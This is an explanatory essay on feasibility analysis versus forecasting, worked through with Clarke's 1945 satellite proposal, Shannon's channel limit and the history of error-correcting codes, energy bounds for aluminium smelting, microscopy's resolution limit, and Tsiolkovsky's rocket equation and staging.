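# Reasoning about what long research effort could achieve, without forecasting

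## What does it mean to say that research could achieve something?

Feasibility analysis of future technology is the study of what people could build with enough skilled work, given the laws of nature as scientists now understand them. Physicists and engineers used it to reason about spaceflight, computers and molecular-scale machinery long before anyone could build them, and some researchers now apply it to robotics and artificial intelligence (AI). It typically produces a feasibility claim, which is a claim that people can build or reach something under stated conditions. Such a claim leaves open whether they will and when, whereas a forecast is a claim about what will happen, usually with a date or a probability.

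Readers often confuse claims about what is possible with forecasts. In a discussion of *How and why to read Drexler on AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader dismissed Eric Drexler, the American engineer best known for his writing on nanotechnology, for a record of "extremely poor long-term prediction". Another replied that Drexler had almost entirely stopped trying to predict when technologies would arrive, and that people should read him for what is possible. The reply also credited him with one real forecast, from 1986, that a global hypertext system would be available within a decade. Anyone can check that forecast against the date it gave, but a critic who wants to refute a claim about what chemistry allows has to challenge the chemistry.

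### Four claims about one satellite

Much of the confusion comes from treating four claims as one, though they need different evidence. An early proposal for communications satellites helps to distinguish them. In October 1945 Arthur C. Clarke, a Royal Air Force radar officer who later became famous as a science fiction writer, published a four-page article in the magazine *Wireless World*. *Extra-Terrestrial Relays* (Clarke, 1945) proposed putting three stations in an orbit high enough that each would take a day to circle the Earth. Each station would therefore stay above one point on the equator, and could relay radio and television signals between places that no ground transmitter could link.

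| Claim | For the relay satellites | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Known law permits it | A body can circle the Earth in one day and so stay above one point on the equator | A conflict with a well-tested law, or evidence that the law itself is wrong |
| A sound design for it exists | Three stations that run on sunlight and travel up on multistage rockets could serve the world | An error in the calculations, or a part that cannot do its job and has no substitute |
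| A stated effort would reach it | A given sum over a given number of years would put the stations into service | A competent programme that spends the sum and falls short, or proof that a necessary step costs more |
| It will exist by a date | The stations will be in service by 1995 | The date passes without them |

Only the claim with a date is a forecast. If it is true, natural law must permit the satellites and some amount of effort must be enough to produce them. Those conditions don't imply the forecast, because people may never buy a machine even if it is physically possible, well designed and affordable. A forecaster also doesn't need a design. For example, a doctor may reasonably expect a better malaria vaccine in twenty years without being able to describe one.

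A false claim about what physical law permits can be refuted very quickly. Suppose Clarke had wanted his satellite to stay above London. The plane of any unpowered orbit round the Earth passes through the Earth's centre, so whatever the budget, a satellite that passes over London, at 51 degrees north, must also pass over 51 degrees south.

A failed project is weaker evidence that a goal is impossible than it seems. Around 1960 the US Defense Department set out to build Advent, a satellite for the 24-hour orbit. According to Whalen's *Communications Satellites*, a history on NASA's website, the department cancelled it in 1962 because the spacecraft was complex, the launcher was late and the project was over budget. Observers took the cancellation to mean that satellites in that orbit had no future. The first one worked the following year, and by the 1990s the industry was selling spacecraft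 that looked much like the discredited Advent. The cancellation had shown only that one team could not build the satellite with the launcher and budget it had.

An effort-conditional claim is a claim about what people would achieve if they spent a stated amount of money, labour or time. It goes untested if nobody spends that amount, and it is too vague to refute if the author gives no amount, as in "with enough research". *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), from the research institute Epoch AI, calls for more careful work of this sort. An analyst would define one technology concretely, assume a number of AI workers, their speed and their access to physical equipment, and estimate the time or resources they would need. Planners ask a related question when they use backcasting, which starts from a chosen future state and works back to the steps needed to reach it.

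Forecasters need all of this and also a theory of how societies adopt technology. Fisher and Severini argue in *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) that the prominent debates about AI's future are best understood as philosophical disagreements about the history and future of technological change, and much less as disagreements about the technologies themselves. If they are right, two people could agree on every detail of a design and still disagree by fifty years about when it will arrive.

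### Upper and lower bounds

Claims about how well a technology could perform are usually bounds. An upper bound is a level of performance that no system of the stated kind can exceed. A lower bound is a level that someone has shown to be achievable, and later designs may exceed it.

Clarke's plan for powering his stations illustrates both an upper and a lower bound. Above the atmosphere, sunlight delivers 1.35 kilowatts to every square metre that faces the sun. A round mirror 50 metres in radius has an area of about 7,850 square metres, so it intercepts about 10,600 kilowatts. This is an upper bound because energy is conserved, so no engine running on the light from this mirror can put out more on average. Clarke reckoned that at least a quarter of the energy should be available for use, because solar steam engines already ran in tropical countries and would do better in space. His lower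 bound is therefore about 2,650 kilowatts.

An engineer who later gets 4,000 kilowatts from the mirror contradicts neither figure, but one who reports 12,000 has made a mistake. The upper figure deserves more trust because it rests on geometry and a conservation law. The lower one depends on the engine, and Clarke gave no calculation for his quarter, so a strict reader would treat it as an estimate until somebody supplied the calculation.

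A lower bound on what research could achieve still holds if the researchers become more capable. Epoch AI relies on this to reason about AI systems far beyond human ability, whose workings nobody can model. Suppose an analyst could show that a billion AIs, each at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive work, could build some device within a few years. A billion smarter AIs could then build it too, so the analyst only has to model the weaker ones.

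### Where the approach got its name

People reasoned this way long before the method had a name. In 1903, 41 years before any rocket reached space, the Russian rocket theorist Konstantin Tsiolkovsky derived an equation for rocket motion and used it to argue that liquid fuels could propel a rocket to the speeds needed for spaceflight, while gunpowder could not.

The physicist Richard Feynman gave the best-known statement of the attitude in a December 1959 talk about what people could do if the laws of physics are as physicists think they are. Muehlhauser and Hibbard (2014), in *Exploratory Engineering in AI*, recall his example that known physical law straightforwardly implies people should be able to write all 24 volumes of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* on the head of a pin. Feynman based his limits on physical law, not on the laboratory tools of his day. In 2007 Israeli scientists printed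 the whole Hebrew Bible on an area smaller than a pinhead.

Drexler separated the questions more sharply in the third chapter of *Engines of Creation* (1986), asking what is possible, what is achievable and what is desirable. Natural law limits what is possible. What is achievable also depends on where people start from and how technologies develop, so something possible may not be achievable. What is desirable depends on hopes and fears, so physics can't settle it. Drexler's "possible" matches the claim that known law permits something, and his "achievable" includes much of what the claims about design and effort cover.

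Drexler also coined the term "exploratory engineering" for the design and analysis of systems that known science allows but present tools cannot make. Muehlhauser and Hibbard cite his 1991 essay for the name. Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* (2009) quotes him as saying that this work resembles the first, conceptual phase of standard design but has a different purpose. According to LessWrong's *Exploratory engineering*, it leads to an understanding of what some future manufacturing process could produce, rather than to a product. Drexler's example is the rocket. Early in the twentieth century nobody had the skills to build a large aerospace vehicle, but engineers understood the physics of rocket propulsion and could estimate the strength and weight of large aluminium structures with reasonable accuracy. That was enough to make those who studied the matter confident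 of orbital flight. In a passage that appears in Overcoming Bias' *My Critique Of Drexler*, he calls the subject of such work "the timeless implications of known physical law", as opposed to the time-bound consequences of human actions.

Writers disagree about what the method establishes. Muehlhauser and Hibbard describe it as the study of the ultimate limits of devices that nobody has built yet, which would make its results upper bounds. Futurismic describes it as a way to assess the lower bounds of future capabilities. The second description fits a worked design better, because a design with generous margins and well-understood parts shows that engineers could do at least that well, but does not establish the ultimate limit.

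Critics often dismiss this kind of reasoning as talk. In *Theoretical Applied Science*, Nick Szabo replies that critics who say this about nanotechnology are judging it as if it were traditional engineering, with products to bring out. His reply is fair, but it doesn't cover the hopes of some enthusiasts for working devices soon, which he concedes were false optimism that distracts from the real value of the work. Those hopes were forecasts, so critics may judge them by whether they came true.

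### The orbit, worked out

Clarke printed the radius of his orbit, 42,000 kilometres from the Earth's centre, with a graph of how period and speed change with distance. He did not print the derivation, but it takes only school mechanics. A satellite that follows a circle of radius r in time T needs an inward acceleration of 4π²r/T². Gravity has to supply it. At the Earth's surface, a distance R from the centre, gravity produces an acceleration g. It weakens with the square of the distance, so at radius r it produces gR²/r². Setting the two equal gives

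r³ = gR²T² / 4π²

If g is 9.81 metres per second squared, R is 6,371 kilometres and T is 86,164 seconds (23 hours 56 minutes, the time the Earth takes to turn once relative to the stars), the orbit's radius is about 42,150 kilometres. Lakdiva's *The 1945 Proposal by Arthur C. Clarke for Geostationary Satellite Communications* gives a radius of 42,164 kilometres, or 35,787 kilometres above sea level. The two radii differ because the values of g and R used here are rounded.

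Clarke's own numbers give the same radius with less calculation. In the equation, r grows as T to the power two-thirds, which is Kepler's third law. Clarke gave a period of about 90 minutes for an orbit just outside the atmosphere, roughly 6,650 kilometres from the Earth's centre. A day is 16 times as long, so the radius must be larger by a factor of 16 to the power two-thirds, or about 6.35, which makes it about 42,200 kilometres.

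A reader who can do this calculation can check Clarke's claims independently and find a mistake in one of them. Clarke said three stations would cover the whole globe, but a satellite above the equator at that distance sinks to the horizon at about 81 degrees of latitude, so people near either pole would see none of the three.

His estimate of transmitter power can be checked in much the same way. He wanted every receiver in view to get 50 microvolts per metre, the American standard for FM radio. At 42,000 kilometres, a simple aerial would have to radiate 94 kilowatts to achieve this. An array that pointed all its power at the Earth would need about 80 times less, or 1.2 kilowatts. The London television service had needed about 3 kilowatts to cover an area less than fifty miles in radius.

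Clarke acknowledged that nobody had yet shown directly that radio waves pass between the ground and outer space. He gave indirect reasons to think they do (visible light gets through, and radio echoes had come back from meteors at great height). He said direct evidence could come from sending instruments up on a V2, the German wartime rocket, or from listening for radio echoes from the moon.

The rocket calculation is less complete. Clarke found that a rocket with an exhaust speed of 3.3 kilometres per second must start out about 37 times as heavy as it ends up to reach the lowest orbit, a ratio that only a rocket with several stages can achieve. His appendix leaves out the climb from there to the 24-hour orbit, which takes almost another 4 kilometres per second. Engineers in the 1960s had to provide upper stages for this climb.

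The satellites that were eventually launched looked nothing like what Clarke had described. He had imagined each relay as a space station with living quarters, laboratories and regular rocket flights to relieve and feed the crew. The transistor did not exist in 1945, and according to CBS News, he thought crews would have to replace used vacuum tubes. In his foreword to Tedeschi's *Live Via Satellite* (1989), Clarke admits that he did not foresee how transistors and miniaturisation would let small robots do the work of inhabited stations. He says the first truly stationary television satellite was Syncom III, in August 1964. Early Bird, the first commercial one, followed in April 1965, and by 2021 there were more than 500 active satellites in geostationary orbit, according to Lakdiva.

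The orbital argument held because it did not depend on having a crew aboard. The crews were part of one design, and builders found a lighter, cheaper design that did the same job, as a lower bound allows. Syncom's success does not prove that the crewed version would have worked, since nobody tried it. One good case is also weak evidence about the method in general. Epoch AI, which offers Tsiolkovsky and Clarke as successes, acknowledges that it chose them to make its point and that the record might look much less favorable if all the failed attempts were included.

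### The same satellites in a forecast, a scenario and a novel

Clarke also forecast when technologies would arrive, but his dates were wrong. In *Peacetime Uses for V2*, a letter printed in *Wireless World* in February 1945, Clarke (1945) put the relay satellites he analysed "perhaps half a century ahead". They took less than twenty years. In the October article, he thought it unlikely that atomic-powered rockets, which he had not analysed, would take as much as twenty years, but none flew in that time.

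Better dates would have needed a different kind of evidence. A forecast needs a date or a probability, a definition of the event precise enough to settle later whether it happened, and evidence about budgets, customers and rival technologies. John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories began to collect such evidence in 1954 and 1955. According to Whalen, Pierce estimated that a satellite could carry 1,000 telephone calls at once, against 36 for the first transatlantic telephone cable, which cost 30 to 50 million dollars. At the cable's price per call, the satellite's capacity comes to about a billion dollars, and Pierce wondered whether a satellite would be worth that much. Even with such evidence, the outcome depended on choices. COMSAT, the company that ran the first commercial system, had enough capital for dozens of satellites in medium orbits, but it chose the 24-hour orbit for several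 reasons, including cost.

Some forecasts also help to bring about what they predict. At a meeting in October 1961, Clarke passed on a suggestion that the 1964 Tokyo Olympics would make a good target for a stationary satellite. The director of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, who was in the audience, told Vice President Johnson, who included it in his speech the next evening. Clarke recalls in Tedeschi that he then felt confident enough to predict, in a 1962 book, live transmissions from Tokyo in most large cities. His confidence came from Johnson's speech, not from the radius of the orbit. Experimental satellites did carry parts of the Games.

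A scenario is an account of one way that events might go, with no claim that they will. A writer in 1945 might have begun with leftover V2s, then had two rival powers race to put up the first relay, and ended with a quarrel over who decides what a continent watches. The writer should give a cause for each step and say plainly that events could go differently. Clarke saw his nonfiction in roughly this way. Satellite Today (1999) quotes him as saying that he tried to outline possible futures, while pointing out that unexpected inventions or events can make any forecast "absurd in a very few years".

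A novel needs less engineering detail than a technical proposal and more attention to people. Clarke included communications satellites in his own first novel, *Prelude to Space* (1950), and fiction may also have given him part of the idea. In 1942 and 1943 George O. Smith, who was then developing radar fuses, published magazine stories about a crewed station that relayed messages between Earth and Venus when the sun was in the way. Clarke had read and enjoyed the stories, and he thought it quite possible that they had influenced him without his noticing. He claimed credit for the first detailed technical account of a global system.

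Analysis differs from fiction in how authors treat what they cannot support, not in how good their research is, since a novelist may get every orbit right. An analyst states the assumptions, shows the calculations so that others can repeat them, and drops whatever lacks support, even if that makes the machine duller. A novelist can invent a faster ship because the plot needs one. Clarke's article does not always meet the analyst's standard. The atomic rockets in its epilogue come with no design at all, but the argument for the relays does not depend on them.

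But a reader in 1945 could not have worked out from field strength what people would do with a transmitter that reaches two-fifths of the planet. Whalen, writing about fifty years later, judged that the obstacles to broadcasting straight into homes were political, social and artistic, and ultimately a matter of what viewers would pay for. Clarke, looking back, thought ruefully of all the soap operas and laxative commercials. Writers of fiction and scenarios can address such matters directly, because they have to decide how people use the technology in their daily lives. The critical study *Arthur C. Clarke* suggests that his characters may one day count as his most significant prediction, because they live much as more and more people now do. The novelist Gregory Benford singles out that passage for praise on the book's University of Illinois Press page. Nobody can check this prediction the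 way they can check an orbit, but it concerns how people would live, which Clarke's 1945 article did not address.

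## How do physical and mathematical laws set upper bounds?

To derive an upper bound, an analyst first defines a class of systems. For the bound of 10,600 kilowatts for Clarke's mirror, the class is every engine that runs on the light from that mirror. The analyst then finds a law that every system in the class obeys, here the conservation of energy, and computes the best performance the law allows. Engineers use the same steps to work out how finely a robot's sensor could measure, or how little energy a computation could use.

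Deriving this bound doesn't require designing an engine, so it applies even to engines nobody has thought of yet. For the same reason, the bound is not evidence that anyone can build an engine that comes close to it.

### The most that a noisy channel can carry

Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, derived the best-known bound of this kind in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948). His class takes in every possible way of sending bits over a channel with a bandwidth of B hertz, a received signal of power S and noise of power N, provided that the noise is a random hiss of equal strength at all frequencies. No method in the class can reliably carry more bits per second than the channel's capacity, which is

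C = B log₂(1 + S/N)

This formula rests on a geometrical law. A signal of bandwidth B carries 2B independent numbers per second, so a message of n numbers corresponds to a point in n-dimensional space. Noise shifts each point by a distance of about √(nN). The receiver can tell two messages apart only if they lie in separate balls of roughly that radius. All the received points lie in a larger ball of radius √(n(S + N)), and the number of small balls that fit inside it can't exceed the ratio of the volumes, ((S + N)/N)^(n/2). Taking the logarithm and dividing by n gives ½ log₂(1 + S/N) bits for each number sent. Multiplying by the 2B numbers sent per second gives Shannon's formula.

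Suppose a telephone line has a bandwidth of 3,000 hertz and a signal 1,000 times as strong as the noise. Its capacity is 3,000 × log₂(1,001), or about 29,900 bits per second. Doubling the signal's power raises the capacity only to about 32,900. Doubling the bandwidth instead raises it to about 53,800, even though this also doubles the noise.

Shannon also proved that people can in principle get as close to the limit as they like, and most upper bounds come with no such proof. As Costello and Forney (2006) explain in *Channel Coding*, a history of the field, a long code picked at random will almost certainly work at any rate below capacity. But a receiver that decodes by comparing what arrives with every possible message has to make about 2^k comparisons for a message of k bits. For a 1,000-bit message that is roughly 10^301 comparisons, which no computer will ever finish. Shannon had shown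 that good codes exist, but engineers still had to find one that a real machine could decode.

### Fifty years of closing the gap

Engineers measure their distance from Shannon's limit in decibels (dB), a logarithmic scale on which 3 dB is a factor of about two and 10 dB is a factor of ten. A sender who uses no code and accepts one wrong bit in 100,000 needs a signal 7.8 dB above the limit, which is six times the minimum power.

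A code adds check digits to the message so that the receiver can correct errors. Richard Hamming, a colleague of Shannon's, devised the first codes, and Marcel Golay soon published a stronger one. According to Costello and Forney, a 31-digit Hamming code needs 0.9 dB less power than sending without a code at the same error rate, and Golay's 23-digit code needs 2.3 dB less. These savings overstate the codes' progress toward Shannon's limit, because check digits use extra bandwidth, and the limit on power is lower when the sender uses more bandwidth. Golay's code was still about 7.2 dB from the limit for its own rate.

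Progress stayed slow partly because most coding theorists pursued the wrong goal. They used algebra to build codes in which any two messages differ in as many digits as possible. Their decoders also started by rounding each incoming signal to a 0 or a 1, which discards information about how clear the signal was and loses 2 to 3 dB. Codes that reach the limit turned out to look much more like Shannon's random ones, and some of the best do badly on the measure the algebraists were trying to maximise.

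By April 1971 some coding theorists were discouraged. At a workshop in Florida, Ned Weldon gave what people remember as the "coding is dead" talk, in which he compared his colleagues to rats kept too long in a pen. Irwin Jacobs waved an integrated circuit and said it was the future of coding. Jacobs proved closer to the truth. During the 1970s NASA adopted a combination of two codes, one wrapped inside the other, that came within about 2.5 dB of the Shannon limit. Anyone at the workshop could have calculated how much room for improvement was left, but not which line of research would produce the improvement.

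The big advance came from outside the coding community. Claude Berrou, a professor of circuit design, had begun by wondering how to put an existing decoder on a chip. In 1993, *Near Shannon Limit Error-Correcting Coding and Decoding*, by Berrou, Glavieux and Thitimajshima, introduced turbo codes. The sender transmits the message with two sets of check digits. A simple encoder produces the first set, and an identical encoder produces the second from the same bits in a scrambled order. The receiver has a decoder for each set, which estimates how likely every bit is to be a 1. The two decoders then swap estimates and recalculate, each passing on only the information the other lacks so that the same evidence doesn't count twice.

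Berrou and colleagues simulated 128 blocks of 65,536 bits. After 18 rounds of decoding, their code was 0.7 dB from the limit. Some accounts give 0.5 dB for the same code because they measure from the slightly higher limit that applies when a sender uses only two signal levels. Many experts didn't believe either number. Costello and Forney recall comments such as "It can't be true; they must have made a 3 dB error". Other laboratories confirmed the result within a year.

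Codes more than thirty years old closed most of the remaining gap. By 1962 Robert Gallager, then a doctoral student, had invented low-density parity-check (LDPC) codes, in which each check covers only a few digits and the decoder passes probabilities back and forth between digits and checks. They were far too complex for the electronics of the time, which explains why they were neglected in the 1960s and 1970s. Costello and Forney find it harder to explain why coding theorists kept ignoring them until the mid-1990s. Researchers with backgrounds in physics and computer science then rediscovered them, and other researchers found that the codes improve if some digits take part in many more checks than the rest.

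In *On the design of low-density parity-check codes*, Chung, Forney and colleagues (2001) used this idea to design a code that they calculated would come within 0.0045 dB of the limit with extremely long blocks. In a simulation, a somewhat simpler code with blocks of ten million digits came within 0.04 dB at an error rate of one bit in a million.

| Stage | Distance from the limit (dB) | Power used, as a multiple of the minimum |
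|---|---|---|
| No code | 7.8 | 6.0 |
| Golay's code, 1949 | 7.2 | 5.3 |
| NASA standard, 1970s | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| Turbo code, 1993 | 0.7 (0.5 for two signal levels) | 1.17 (1.12) |
| LDPC code, 2001, simulated | 0.04 | 1.009 |
| LDPC code, 2001, calculated | 0.0045 | 1.001 |

The LDPC distances are measured from the limit for two signal levels, so the fair comparison is with the turbo code's 0.5 dB. They are also records rather than everyday performance. A receiver has to wait a long time for a block of ten million digits, and the codes entering use on spacecraft in 2006 came within about 1 dB of the limit.

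Researchers can rarely measure decades of work against a limit known from the start. In coding they can, and progress toward the limit was uneven. The first good codes barely narrowed the gap, the next twenty-five years or so removed nearly 5 dB, and turbo codes then removed most of the rest in one step. Faster electronics accounted for a good deal of this progress. Costello and Forney estimate that the technology of 2006 was on the order of a million times faster than in 1971, so designers could use decoders that Gallager's generation could only describe on paper.

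### Energy use in an aluminium smelter

Industrial energy use compares less favourably with its physical limit. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Bandwidth Study on Energy Use and Potential Energy Saving Opportunities* (2017) for aluminium is part of a series that sets out four levels of energy use for an industry. The lowest is the thermodynamic minimum, the least energy that the laws of thermodynamics allow for a given transformation. Electrolysis, in which an electric current separates the metal from the oxygen in its ore, uses the most energy of any step in making new aluminium.

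| Level | What it assumes | Electrolysis (kWh per kg of aluminium) |
|---|---|---|
| Current typical | Average US practice in 2010 | 15.1 |
| State of the art | The best existing technology anywhere in the world | 11.7 |
| Practical minimum | Success of technologies now in research and development | 7.9 |
| Thermodynamic minimum | Ideal conditions, with no losses | About 6.0 |

The table converts the department's figures from British thermal units per pound. The department's published savings percentages imply the last figure.

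The thermodynamic minimum is the least work that can drive a reaction at a fixed temperature and pressure. It equals the change in Gibbs free energy, which any chemist can calculate without knowing who is building smelters or how well research is going.

The practical minimum depends on both. For aluminium, the analysts searched for current applied research worldwide, on topics such as new electrolytic cells and ways of making the metal without electrolysis. They excluded many technologies for lack of data. Where several competed for the same job, they counted only the most efficient one and assumed that it would succeed. Where they had no data to cite, they used estimates from Subodh Das, one of the study's authors, who drew on conference presentations and talks with experts. U.S. Department of Energy analysts call the resulting figures speculative, and they left out costs. Cresko (2021),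 who led the development of the studies at the department, draws the same contrast in a set of slides, where he says his team models the practical minimum from plausible savings but calculates the thermodynamic minimum analytically.

The practical minimum is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on what engineers can do. The new cells may fail, in which case 7.9 is too optimistic, or somebody may invent a better cell next year. The state of the art is a lower bound on achievable performance, at least where it rests on measurements from working plants.

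The department has changed its mind about what lies beyond the practical minimum. For the steel industry, Jamison, Kramer and colleagues (2015), in *Bandwidth Study on Energy Use and Potential Energy Saving Opportunities*, put yearly energy use at 999 trillion British thermal units, the state of the art at 759 and the practical minimum at 609. Their percentages imply a thermodynamic minimum of about 380. They labelled everything between 609 and that minimum "impractical" because more investment might bring no further savings. The aluminium study keeps the label but gives a weaker reason, that nobody has yet demonstrated anything better at any physical scale, and adds that technologies that are still theoretical may eventually get closer to the minimum. The weaker reason is more defensible, since a list of current projects can't show where progress will stop.

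Typical American smelters in 2010 used about two and a half times the thermodynamic minimum energy, although the basic process dates from 1886. A process without losses would have to run infinitely slowly, and the department expects that no factory will ever reach the minimum. Shannon proved that codes could approach his limit, but nobody has proved that a smelter could approach its minimum while producing metal at a useful rate. The gap therefore isn't good evidence that the engineers were lazy or that a large saving is possible.

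For some steps, the minimum energy is almost useless as a target. Rolling a slab into sheet changes little besides its shape, so the minimum is close to zero in the ideal case, where the plant recovers all the heat and work it puts in. That bound is correct, but it doesn't help an engineer design a better rolling mill.

### When a correct bound misleads

An upper bound can be wrong because someone miscalculated or because the supposed law is false. A correct bound can still mislead readers if they apply it to systems outside the class it covers.

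Typical American plants in 2010 used about 1.8 kilowatt-hours to process, melt and cast a kilogram of recycled aluminium, according to U.S. Department of Energy figures. That is less than a third of the thermodynamic minimum for electrolysis, which is 6.0 kilowatt-hours per kilogram. Recycling can use less because the metal has already been separated from its oxygen. The 6.0 kilowatt-hour minimum therefore applies to electrolysis, not to every way of supplying aluminium.

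Telephone modems passed a limit in much the same way. The V.34 standard of 1994, which Costello and Forney call the "ultimate modem standard" (their quotation marks), eventually reached 33,600 bits per second by sending up to 3,429 symbols a second. By Shannon's formula, that speed needs a signal at least 890 times as strong as the noise. Reaching 56,000 bits per second in the same bandwidth would take a signal more than 82,000 times as strong as the noise, so an engineer could reasonably have concluded that no ordinary line could carry data that fast.

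Four years later the V.90 standard offered up to 56,000 bits per second in one direction. Telephone companies had by then replaced most of their long-distance network with digital links, and much of the noise that affected older modems came from rounding when the exchange converted their tones into numbers. V.90 let an internet provider send its data straight into the digital network, which removed that step on the way to the customer. Shannon's formula still held, but the channel no longer behaved like an analogue line with noise along its whole length.

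The most famous case comes from microscopy. In 1873 the German physicist Ernst Abbe argued that a light microscope can't separate two points that are closer together than about

d = λ / (2n sin α)

where λ is the wavelength of the light, n is the refractive index of the material between the specimen and the lens, and α is half the angle of the cone of light that the lens collects. For green light of 550 nanometres and a very good lens, with n sin α at about 1.4, d is just under 200 nanometres. Many of the structures inside a living cell are smaller than that.

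Abbe's limit applies if neighbouring points send out their light at the same time, so that their blurred images overlap. An experimenter can avoid this with fluorescent molecules by switching them on and off. In 1994 Stefan Hell and Jan Wichmann proposed using one laser beam to make the molecules glow and a second, ring-shaped beam to switch off all but those in the middle. Abbe's limit still applies to both beams, but a stronger ring switches off molecules closer to its centre, which shrinks the glowing spot by a factor of about √(1 + I/Iₛ), where I is the strength of the ring and Iₛ is a constant of the dye. If the ring is 99 times as strong as Iₛ, a 200-nanometre spot shrinks to 20 nanometres.

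In 2006 other groups reported another method, which switches on only a few scattered molecules at a time. Each one still appears as a blur about 200 nanometres wide, but a computer can locate the centre of a lone blur to within roughly its width divided by the square root of the number of photons collected. A hundred photons therefore give a precision of about 20 nanometres. Thousands of such exposures are combined into a picture. Eric Betzig, Hell and William Moerner shared the 2014 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this line of work. The extra detail requires fluorescent labels and either intense light or long recording times, and Abbe's limit still applies to unlabelled specimens viewed through an ordinary microscope.

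Before accepting a bound as the limit of what people can achieve, an analyst should list its assumptions and ask which ones a designer could give up. The bound on Clarke's mirror assumes the conservation of energy, the strength of sunlight near the Earth, the size of the mirror and the decision to run on sunlight at all. No designer can give up the conservation of energy, and the strength of sunlight is fixed for as long as the station has to relay signals between places on Earth. But Clarke chose the mirror's size and the power source himself, and a designer who needed 20,000 kilowatts could build a larger mirror or install a reactor.

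When a designer gets past one limit by dropping an assumption behind it, another limit usually applies, and it may be close to the first. V.90 modems relied on digital links that carried at most 64,000 bits per second, so they had little room to improve. Aluminium recyclers can't produce more metal than they collect as scrap. In a microscope that locates molecules one at a time, precision depends on how many photons a dye molecule emits before it bleaches, though chemists can raise that number by making better dyes.

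## How can a design on paper show that something could be built?

A single design is enough to establish a lower bound on what people can achieve, whereas proving an upper bound requires covering every possible design in a class. Suppose an engineer describes a machine that relies only on well-tested science and materials with known properties, and shows that it meets a specification with margin to spare. People can then achieve at least that performance, even if nobody ever builds the machine.

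A critic can attack a design's science, its arithmetic, or the engineer's list of things that might go wrong. The list is the hardest to defend because it may leave out problems nobody has thought of. Builders usually find such problems by testing a prototype. An engineer whose machine can't be built with present tools has to work without one, as Tsiolkovsky did with the rocket.

### The rocket equation

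Tsiolkovsky, a schoolteacher in the small Russian town of Kaluga, worked on rockets almost entirely in theory. *Exploration of the Universe with Reaction Machines* (Tsiolkovsky, 1903) first considers balloons and cannons. A small balloon would need an envelope five times lighter than cigarette paper to lift a kilogram of instruments to 27 kilometres. A cannon as tall as the Eiffel Tower could in theory fire a shell 300 kilometres up, but everything inside would weigh about 1,001 times as much as usual while the shell was in the barrel. He proposed a rocket instead, with liquid hydrogen and liquid oxygen as his main example of a propellant.

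A rocket moves forward by throwing mass backward. Suppose it has mass m and expels a small mass dm at a speed u relative to itself. Total momentum stays the same, so the rocket's speed rises by an amount dv, where m dv = u dm. Each kilogram of propellant therefore adds more speed as the rocket gets lighter. Adding up all these gains gives

change in speed = u × ln(initial mass / final mass)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Every time the rocket halves its mass, it gains the same amount of speed, about 0.69u.

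To find u, Tsiolkovsky looked up how much heat hydrogen gives off when it burns in oxygen. If all that heat became motion, the exhaust would leave at 5,700 metres per second. By his equation, a rocket that starts out four times as heavy as it ends up then reaches 7.9 kilometres per second, about enough to circle the Earth just above the atmosphere. If it starts out seven times as heavy, it reaches 11.1 kilometres per second, almost enough to leave the Earth for good.

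Tsiolkovsky's exhaust speed was too high. It is an upper bound, because no engine turns all its heat into motion, and modern hydrogen engines reach about 4,400 metres per second. A careful designer would not use an upper bound to argue for what people can achieve. Tsiolkovsky himself called his energy figure somewhat exaggerated.

A launcher also loses speed to gravity and air resistance on the way up. Tsiolkovsky worked out the effect of gravity on a rocket that climbs straight up. If the engine pushes with three times the rocket's weight, gravity takes away a third of the speed. If it pushes with exactly the rocket's weight, the rocket hovers until the propellant runs out, then falls. Real launchers lose less because they soon tilt toward the horizontal. The table uses an orbital speed of 7.8 kilometres per second and adds 1.6, a typical figure, for all losses.

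| Propellant | Exhaust speed (km/s) | Mass ratio for 7.8 km/s, no losses | Mass ratio for 9.4 km/s, with losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen and oxygen, Tsiolkovsky's figure | 5.7 | 3.9 | 5.2 |
| Hydrogen and oxygen, modern engine | 4.4 | 5.9 | 8.5 |
| Kerosene and oxygen, modern engine | 3.1 | 12 | 21 |
| Gunpowder, if all its heat became motion | 2.45 | 24 | 46 |
| Gunpowder, simple rocket | 0.8 | 17,000 | 127,000 |

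The mass ratio is the initial mass divided by the final mass. The fourth row assumes that gunpowder releases about 3 megajoules of heat per kilogram.

The last row shows why Tsiolkovsky ruled out gunpowder. But under the equation, any exhaust speed can produce any final speed with enough propellant, so the case against gunpowder also depends on how much the empty rocket weighs.

### What staging adds

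Suppose a hydrogen rocket weighs 100 tonnes at launch, and its tanks, engines and frame weigh 15 per cent as much as its propellant. To reach orbit it has to gain 9.4 kilometres per second, which means burning 88.2 tonnes of propellant and leaving 11.8 tonnes. But its tanks, engines and frame would weigh 13.2 tonnes, so it can't reach orbit even without a payload.

A two-stage rocket with the same 100-tonne starting mass gains 4.7 kilometres per second from each stage. The lower stage burns 65.6 tonnes of propellant and falls away, taking 9.8 tonnes of empty structure with it. The upper stage starts at 24.5 tonnes and burns 16.1, leaving 8.4 tonnes in orbit, including 6 tonnes of payload. The engines and materials are no better than before, but the rocket no longer has to carry the lower stage's empty structure all the way to orbit.

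Staging would help gunpowder too, but not enough. With the same 15 per cent and an exhaust speed of 0.8 kilometres per second, a ten-stage rocket would weigh about 7,600 tonnes for every kilogram it put into orbit. No law of physics forbids such a rocket, and a better powder engine would make it much smaller. From 1961, American Scout rockets launched satellites using only solid fuel, which was much stronger than gunpowder. Tsiolkovsky's claim that liquid fuels could reach orbit was therefore more secure than a claim that solid fuels never could, because the second claim would have had to hold for every solid fuel and every number of stages.

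The 1903 calculation is for a single rocket. The European Space Agency's page *Konstantin Tsiolkovsky* credits him with the idea of reaching orbital speed with a multistage rocket, but gives no date for it. Tsiolkovsky's *Selected Works* (2006) dates *Cosmic Rocket Trains*, his study of staging, to 1929.

### What Tsiolkovsky left out

Tsiolkovsky did not claim to have designed a working rocket. He wrote that he was often guessing, and that a full solution would take a thousand times more work than he had done.

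He suggested that a compass needle, a spot of focused sunlight or a pair of spinning discs could detect that the rocket was turning, and that shifting weights inside it, or control surfaces near the mouth of the exhaust tube, could correct its course. To keep the tube from melting, he proposed a jacket of circulating liquid metal and a lining of carbon or tungsten. He did no detailed work on any of these ideas. The V2 later used spinning gyroscopes and vanes in the exhaust for guidance.

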